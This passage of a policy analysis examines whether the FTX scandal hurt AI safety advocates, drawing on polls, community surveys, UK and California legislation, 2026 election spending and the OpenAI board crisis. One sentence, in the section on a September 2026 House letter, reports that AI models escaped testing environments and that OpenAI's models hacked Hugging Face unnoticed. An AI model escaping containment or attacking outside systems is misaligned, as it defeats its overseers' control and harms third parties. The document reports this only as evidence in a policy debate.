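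OpenAI, like Anthropic, had a documented tie to effective altruism, through a 2017 grant from Open Philanthropy. Yet the Pentagon reached a deal with OpenAI within hours of breaking with Anthropic. Amodei told his employees that the "safety layer" in that deal was "safety theater", and that the Pentagon disfavored Anthropic because it had not supported Trump, had backed AI regulation and had kept to its limits. None of these reasons involved Bankman-Fried. Amodei was not neutral, and Anthropic's ties to the movement were much closer than OpenAI's, but his explanation fits the sequence of events.

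If FTX had never existed, the Pentagon would very likely still have punished Anthropic, and Sacks would still have opposed the groups that wanted stricter rules, but the name they called their opponents would have been less familiar. A commentator like Strom would have lost more, because the fraud was central to his argument.

### Whether the attacks changed policy

Within days of the ban on Anthropic, the Treasury, the State Department and other agencies moved to stop using Claude, and more than a hundred corporate customers contacted the company with doubts about working with it. Lin suspended the ban on March 26. By April the National Security Agency and NASA were reportedly using Mythos, Anthropic's new and most powerful model, and Amodei was discussing it with senior White House officials. This interest in Mythos suggests that the administration did not believe effective altruism's influence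 made Anthropic's software dangerous.

Pressure for AI rules, meanwhile, came from Trump's own supporters. In May, more than 60 people loyal to him, including his former strategist Steve Bannon, signed a letter from a campaign called Humans First, asking him to have the government examine and approve the most powerful new models before release. According to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*, effective altruists had played a part in the campaign's origins, and some of Trump's allies suspected it was "astroturf", a fake grassroots movement.

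Trump signed a pared-back oversight order anyway, according to Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming*. The campaigner Amy Kremer called it a win. By then, Humans First had split its left and right wings because organizers found that the two needed different language. The campaign partly succeeded despite its links to effective altruism, though Trump had reason to listen to the signers, who could influence his voters. Sacks was also losing influence. He had stepped back from day-to-day AI policy by June, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), and other officials were taking over.

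After the September campaign, Trump's position softened further. According to the Washington Examiner, he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on October 4, an AI task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In early November, Reuters reported, he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they did not leave the country far behind China. His officials may have wanted every safety measure to sound like effective altruism, but he was still open to some.

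He had not adopted the advocates' program either. Bloomberg reported that on November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". His condition about China, which Sacks had been pressing a year earlier, would have limited what any advocate could win from him, regardless of who funded the advocacy.

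## Whether the damage lasted: surveys, access and laws

Whether FTX did lasting damage to AI safety advocates is easier to judge from several years of polls, government appointments, votes on bills and election spending than from an official's speech or letter, which shows what the official wanted to criticize that day. The biggest gap in this evidence is that the pollsters questioned the public and effective altruists, but not legislators or their aides.

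### What the public knows about effective altruism

Most of the polling comes from Rethink Priorities, a research organization that grew out of the effective altruism movement and so has an interest in favorable results. But it is stricter than commercial pollsters about who counts as having heard of the movement.

Estimates of how many people know of effective altruism depend heavily on how strictly a survey checks their knowledge. In 2023 YouGov reported, from a survey of 1,000 people, that 22 percent of Americans were familiar with the term. A sample of that size is usually accurate to within about three percentage points, but that margin covers only chance variation in who answered. It doesn't cover people who think they know the term because they recognize the words "effective" and "altruism", or who dislike admitting ignorance. When Rethink Priorities put an invented term, "Globally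 neutral advocacy", on its list, 8 percent of people claimed to have heard of it.

Rethink Priorities therefore asks anyone who claims to know effective altruism to explain it. Under its permissive standard, the explanation must at least allude to the movement's core ideas. Its stringent standard requires a clear reference to one of those ideas, such as doing the most good through charity or a career, or to a person or scandal associated with the movement. Its reply to YouGov, *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?*, compares surveys from before and after the collapse. Ranges in parentheses are margins of error.

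| Survey | Claimed to know the term | Passed the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, May 2022, 6,130 people | 19% | 2.6% |
| Rethink Priorities, October 2023 | 16% (13.0–20.4%) | 3% (1.7–4.4%), or about 1% on a stricter check |
| YouGov, 2023, 1,000 people | 22% | No check |
| Rethink Priorities, February–April 2025, about 5,600 people | 12% | 1–2%, or under 1% on the stringent standard |

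The scandal did not make effective altruism widely known, which weakens one argument that FTX influenced the Trump administration's attacks. Hegseth used the term as an insult without explaining it. Judging by these surveys, few of his readers would have known it from FTX or anywhere else, so most had to infer that it was an insult from nearby words such as "sanctimonious". Publicity in 2026 may have raised awareness since the last survey.

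Few people who had heard of effective altruism mentioned FTX when surveyed about the movement. Between November 2022 and February 2023, interviewers asked university students what the term meant and where they had first heard it. Of the 233 who had come across it, 13 (5.6 percent, plus or minus about three points) mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried, according to *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*, a round-up of surveys from June 2023. In surveys of the wider public, about 1 percent of those who knew of the movement mentioned FTX. A commenter objected that these questions would miss people who thought less of the movement because of the scandal but defined the term without mentioning it, and suggested asking directly whether people had any concerns.

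The 2025 survey came closer to doing that. Between 65 and 70 percent of those who knew of effective altruism felt positive about it, and 20 to 28 percent felt negative. About 1 percent of the 5,600 respondents, or 56 people, met the stringent standard for knowing of the movement. Within this group, those who had also heard of FTX gave the movement an average rating of 4.4, against 5.6 among those who had not. The gap is probably not due to chance (p = .008), but its size is uncertain because the group is so small. It also does not prove that FTX lowered anyone's opinion, since people who know of both may follow business news more closely, or may have learned of the movement only because of the scandal.

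Public awareness of FTX is declining. In a Rethink Priorities survey of 4,890 adults in the summer of 2024, 19 percent said they had heard of FTX and 22 percent said the same of Bankman-Fried. By early 2025, those shares had fallen to 16 and 20 percent.

Rethink Priorities also surveyed people who had never heard of effective altruism. It described effective altruists to them as people who use "reasoning and evidence" to work out how to help most, and who mostly support charities working on global poverty, factory farming or long-term risks such as AI. Of these respondents, 57 percent reacted positively, 36 percent neutrally and 7 percent negatively. Democrats liked the idea more than Republicans did, by 67 to 50 percent, and support had slipped most among Republicans since the previous summer. The respondents did not know the movement's reputation, so FTX can't explain the gap between the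 parties. Some Republicans evidently dislike the idea itself or the causes listed.

The public has come to worry about AI without the movement's help. In September 2026 Forlini cited a Politico poll in which 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. An advocate who warns a senator about that risk can point to concern among the senator's own voters, very few of whom could explain effective altruism.

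Officials may differ from the public. Rethink Priorities found that awareness was highest among men, people aged 25 to 45, the well paid and graduates of top universities, a description that fits many congressional aides. The 2023 round-up mentions claims that people in policy were "unusually spooked" by FTX. It calls these claims plausible, though one of its writers suspected that effective altruists in policy overestimated how much outsiders cared. No survey evidence supported either view.

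### How effective altruists themselves reacted

The damage was much clearer inside the movement. Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results* covers 1,312 effective altruists who answered questions about the collapse in December 2022. On average, they rated their satisfaction with the community about half a point lower on a ten-point scale than they recalled it being at the start of November. Among the 951 who gave both ratings, 43 percent rated their current satisfaction lower and 4 percent rated it higher. These figures may understate the drop, because people who are very dissatisfied with a movement usually leave it and stop answering its surveys.

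| Question, December 2022 | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| FTX gave me concerns about the movement's central organizations | 58% |
| FTX gave me concerns about the community and its norms | 55% |
| I am less likely to associate with effective altruism publicly | 38% |
| I have lost substantial trust in its leaders or public figures | 31% |
| FTX gave me concerns about its principles or philosophy | 25% |

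The survey mostly reached people who were already quite involved. The angriest members may have been more eager to respond or may already have left, and Rethink Priorities could not tell which effect was larger. The survey found that members who prioritized long-term causes, including AI, were less concerned than those who cared most about global poverty and mental health, so people working on AI risk were probably among the least likely to give up on the movement because of the fraud.

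*Updates on Community Health Survey Results* (Moss, Elsey and Sleegers, 2024) found no recovery a year later. In a much smaller sample of 398 people, average satisfaction was 6.77, down from 6.99 just after the collapse, and trust in Open Philanthropy and the Centre for Effective Altruism had slipped further. Thirty-one percent of respondents said they had stopped referring to "EA" while still promoting its projects or ideas.

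This distancing by individuals probably matters more for policy than the satisfaction scores do. An aide who meets an AI safety advocate is less likely to hear the words "effective altruism" than before FTX collapsed. The advocate attracts less suspicion, but the aide also learns less about where the advice comes from. Average satisfaction had returned to 7.11 by the movement's next full survey in 2024, close to the 7.16 recorded in 2022.

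### The British government's advisers

In 2023 the British government gave work to people and groups with ties to effective altruism, two of whom also had ties to FTX. That June, Rishi Sunak's government chose the technology investor Ian Hogarth to lead a new taskforce on the most advanced AI models, which had £100 million in initial funding. In September the taskforce announced that Paul Christiano had joined its outside advisory board. It also announced partnerships with the Center for AI Safety and with ARC Evals, the model-testing project that Christiano had started at the Alignment Research Center.

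Both centers had taken FTX grants. While the taskforce was signing them up, the Charity Commission was still investigating Effective Ventures, and a few weeks later FTX's managers asked a court for the Center for AI Safety's records. Neither group seems to have lost its place as a result. Politico criticized the government that September, reporting that people linked to effective altruism were shaping Sunak's AI plans, but the criticism was about their beliefs and influence, much as it was in Washington a month later.

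The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The Labour government elected in 2024 kept it and later renamed it the AI Security Institute.

The British case is good evidence that an FTX grant did not shut a group out of government, but weaker evidence that officials trusted such groups. The government had few independent experts to choose from when it wanted to test advanced models in the summer of 2023, and it might have hired the same people despite private doubts about them. Sunak was also preparing to host an international AI safety summit that November, so he had reason to overlook criticism that might have delayed the work.

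### SB 1047 and its opponents

California's SB 1047 is a harder test, because its opponents had good reason to bring up FTX if they thought it would work. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the center's political arm, told 80,000 Hours that Wiener had become interested in the risks by talking to people in San Francisco. Wiener published an outline and then looked for organizations to help him turn it into a detailed bill. In California, outside organizations can sponsor a bill, meaning they help write and promote it. The Action Fund co-sponsored SB 1047 with Economic Security California Action and the youth group Encode Justice.

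California's AI bill covered models that cost at least $100 million to train. According to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024), developers would have had to disclose how they would prevent large-scale harm and when they would shut a model down. They would also have been liable for catastrophic harms, and a new state board would have overseen them. Less than two years after FTX collapsed, both chambers easily passed the bill, which was co-sponsored by the political arm of a center that had received at least $6.5 million from FTX.

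The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that Google, Meta, OpenAI and many trade associations campaigned against SB 1047, arguing that the state should regulate harmful uses of AI rather than its development. Eight industry and policy groups made the same argument in NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024). They called the dangers "entirely theoretical", since nobody had used a model covered by the bill to cause mass casualties, and said the bill's cost threshold was too vague for developers to know whether it applied to them. They did not mention effective altruism or FTX.

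Members of Congress also objected, which is unusual for a state bill. On August 15 eight House Democrats from California, led by Zoe Lofgren, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill was skewed toward "hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored harms such as deepfakes. Four days later Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to the speaker of the State Assembly that AI safety researchers still disagreed about their field's scope and definitions. Lofgren had signed almost the same criticism in the House Science Committee's letter to NIST eight months earlier, before the bill existed. Lofgren and Eshoo also feared the law would strengthen the largest companies and drive developers away from open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. Former House speaker Nancy Pelosi told KQED that the bill was "as well-intentioned as it is ill-informed".

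Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that a model's size was a poor measure of its danger because a small, specialized model might be as dangerous as a large one. He thought the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. But he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. He did not mention FTX or effective altruism, or question the motives of the bill's sponsors.

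The opponents who attacked the sponsors' motives wrote for the technology industry and its sympathizers. When someone posted a list of organizations that supported the bill and had ties to effective altruism, Garry Tan, the head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, replied "EA just doing EA things," according to Fortune (2024). The policy analyst Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House the following year, made the fullest case in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*. He wrote that the Center for AI Safety had effectively drafted the bill and had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy. He traced Wiener's ties to the movement to their shared work on housing, which Open Philanthropy had funded for years. He also noted that Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, had co-founded a start-up that might have sold services to companies complying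 with the law. After the press reported this, Hendrycks said he would divest.

Ball never mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried, although the center's FTX payments had been public for ten months and would have suited his argument. His complaints about Open Philanthropy and the start-up were more relevant because they concerned money and interests that still existed.

One opponent did bring up Bankman-Fried. *The Past and Future of AI Safety*, published in the newsletter From the New World, quoted its writer's own article in the libertarian magazine Reason. That article named Bankman-Fried first among the billionaires behind the AI safety movement. After the veto, the newsletter again listed him among the donors linked to the Center for AI Safety. That was accurate, but his money had stopped in 2022, long before Wiener wrote the bill.

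The veto can be explained without FTX. The largest AI companies, several of the state's most powerful Democrats and many academics opposed the bill and gave detailed reasons. Reputation may still have somewhat affected how readily they believed its sponsors. A governor who trusted the Center for AI Safety's judgment might have worried less that the bill lacked evidence, but signing it would still have meant going against Pelosi and Google.

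### SB 53, a year later

Newsom signed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. SB 1047 would have made companies liable for the harm their systems caused, and some opponents celebrated its defeat with a "SB 1047 Veto Party" (Zeff, 2025, *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*). The main difference is that SB 53 has no such liability and instead requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It also protects employees who reveal dangers.

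SB 53 includes, in some form, three measures that two critics of SB 1047, Lofgren and Eshoo, had supported in their August 2024 letter: protection for whistleblowers, public reporting requirements and CalCompute, a plan for public computing resources. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom also asked a group of academics to study the subject. Their report, published in June 2025, recommended more transparency and partly answered his objection that SB 1047 lacked an empirical basis.

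The same senator had therefore succeeded on the same subject with a bill that required less, and Encode was again among his sponsors. If the sponsors' reputation had been the main obstacle in 2024, a milder text should not have made so much difference. But other things had changed too. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 outright, whereas it had come to favor SB 1047 only late in the debate, and the Center for AI Safety's political arm was no longer a sponsor. SB 1047 had passed both chambers easily with that group as a sponsor, which makes it hard to attribute any of SB 53's success to the group's absence.

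### The letter of September 2026

On September 16, 2026, two days after Trump called fears about AI a hoax and the Pentagon posted its slogan, ten House members released a letter asking their leaders to take up bills on AI oversight, security and transparency at once. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, organized the letter, and six other Democrats and three Republicans signed it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026).

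Two of the signers, Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, had also signed the 2023 letter that criticized AI safety research as self-referential. Obernolte had opposed SB 1047 as well. Both still called for guardrails, which suggests that their earlier objections were about evidence, as they had said, and not about AI safety itself.

The signers now had a kind of evidence that advocates had lacked in 2023. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that models had escaped their testing environments, and OpenAI had not noticed for about a week that its models had hacked Hugging Face. The signers called these incidents "warning shots" and concluded that Congress could not rely on the companies' testing and reporting.

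The letter is better evidence of concern about AI than of trust in AI safety advocates, because the companies' disclosures would have alarmed many legislators even without visits from advocates. The letter had no immediate result because the House was about to leave for a recess that lasted through the midterm elections.

### AI safety money in the 2026 elections

AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on Democratic and Republican races by mid-October 2026, according to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026). Bankman-Fried's super PAC, Protect Our Future, raised $28.5 million in 2022, nearly all of it from him. The 2026 money came from many more people, including researchers at AI companies. Guardrails Alliance, a group supported by technology workers, had raised $11.7 million.

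Such donors would have had trouble giving on this scale if candidates had still been afraid of them. One of them, Jacob Eliosoff, runs a cryptocurrency investment fund, is active in New York's effective altruism community and gives to candidates of both parties who take AI risk seriously. A reporter describing him in early 2023 would almost certainly have mentioned Bankman-Fried, but Curi did not. Eliosoff said he was trying to counter the industry's money after watching crypto companies influence most candidates' positions in 2024.

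Resentment of outside money persisted, however. Some Democrats complained that Guardrails Alliance was opposing fellow Democrats and might help elect Republicans less inclined to regulate AI. They included the Congressional Hispanic Caucus's campaign committee, which defended Representative Jimmy Gomez against the group. Four years earlier, the committee's chairman had objected to outside support for Carrick Flynn in Oregon. In both races, they complained that well-funded outsiders were working against a Latino Democrat.

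AI companies, their executives and investors gave over $180 million to super PACs and groups that don't have to disclose their donors, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Subtracting the $48 million from that total would not accurately measure the advocates' disadvantage, because the total includes donations by Anthropic, which has often supported regulation, and counts money given, while the $48 million counts money spent.

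White (2026) reported in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that crypto and AI super PACs together spent $250 million, and that most of what they put into competitive races went to candidates who lost. About $170 million of the total was crypto money, so four years after FTX collapsed, its industry was one of the largest political spenders in the country. White wrote that the industry's influence came largely from lawmakers' fear of its money, which is different from trust. But if politicians could work with crypto companies again by 2024, Bankman-Fried's connection to AI safety advocates, most of whom never met him, is unlikely to have seriously deterred politicians from working with those advocates.

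### The OpenAI board crisis

The strongest alternative to FTX as a source of distrust is the firing of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, a year after the collapse. On November 17, 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI dismissed him, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Two of the four directors who removed him had ties to effective altruism. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy before joining CSET, a Georgetown think tank that Open Philanthropy funded. Tasha McCauley had been a trustee of Effective Ventures, and her husband, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, is a long-time effective altruist, according to Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047*.

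The directors explained little, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and Toner and McCauley left the board. Many commentators blamed effective altruism, assuming that the directors had acted out of fear of advanced AI. A law firm's review, which OpenAI summarized in March 2024, found instead that the board had lost trust in Altman and had not acted over the safety of the company's products.

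For an official deciding whether to rely on AI safety advocates, the OpenAI episode was in some ways worse than FTX. Bankman-Fried's crime had nothing to do with AI. At OpenAI, people from the movement had power over a leading AI company, used it suddenly and convinced almost no one that they were right, which reflected directly on their judgment. Someone who thought the directors were justified could instead conclude that companies will overrule the people meant to supervise them, but such people seem to have been a minority at the time.

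The timing also makes it hard to separate the two effects. The House Science Committee wrote to NIST four weeks after Altman's dismissal, and the reported staff revolt over Christiano came four months after the dismissal. Ted Cruz clearly had OpenAI's directors in mind in his 2024 letter to RAND, where he singled out McCauley as an effective altruism advocate and did not mention Bankman-Fried.

Effective altruists, by contrast, gave more weight to FTX than to OpenAI. Moss, Elsey and Sleegers asked people to explain any dissatisfaction with the movement, and 304 did. FTX was a very important reason for 13 percent of them and OpenAI for 4 percent, while cause prioritization was a more common complaint than either, at 22 percent. The survey began less than four weeks after the OpenAI board crisis, which should have made OpenAI easier to remember. Officials may rank the two scandals differently.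 Effective altruists had lost grants, jobs and trust in friends because of FTX, while a Senate aide who worked on technology probably paid much more attention to OpenAI.

### What a clean comparison would need

A researcher could measure the effect of FTX by comparing how officials treated three kinds of AI safety groups before and after November 2022: groups that took FTX money, EA-linked groups that did not, and groups with no tie to the movement. If only the grantees lost meetings, invitations to testify or government contracts, FTX would be the likely cause. If the other EA-linked groups lost access too, the cause would be the movement's reputation, whether or not FTX was responsible for that reputation.

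The main problem with using access to measure the damage is that OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, nineteen days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. Officials who had never given AI much thought suddenly wanted advice on it, so nearly every group in the field gained access in 2023. The grantees could have lost half of the meetings they would otherwise have had because of FTX and still had more than in 2022. Many of the groups did not exist before the collapse, so they have no earlier treatment to compare with what came later. The collapse also removed a major funder, so a group may have held fewer meetings because it could no longer pay its staff.

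Pandemic prevention is less affected by this problem, because Bankman-Fried supported it politically and ChatGPT did not increase demand for it. But Congress was losing interest in pandemics anyway as COVID receded.

Incomplete records also make access hard to measure. British ministers publish their meetings with outside groups every quarter, so a researcher could at least count those. Members of Congress do not have to publish theirs, and US lobbying reports list the chambers and agencies a lobbyist contacted but not the individual offices.

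An experiment could avoid the timing problem. A researcher would send congressional aides the same short memo on AI testing, vary only the description of the group that wrote it, and ask whether they would meet the group. One version would mention an FTX grant, another funding from Coefficient Giving, and another neither. If half of the aides would meet the group with no ties and 40 percent the FTX grantee, the researcher would need about 390 aides for each version, or nearly 1,200 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5 percent significance level. Recruiting that many would be difficult because aides are busy and often forbidden to answer surveys. The experiment would also measure only how aides react now, and many of those who dealt with these groups in 2023 have since left Congress.
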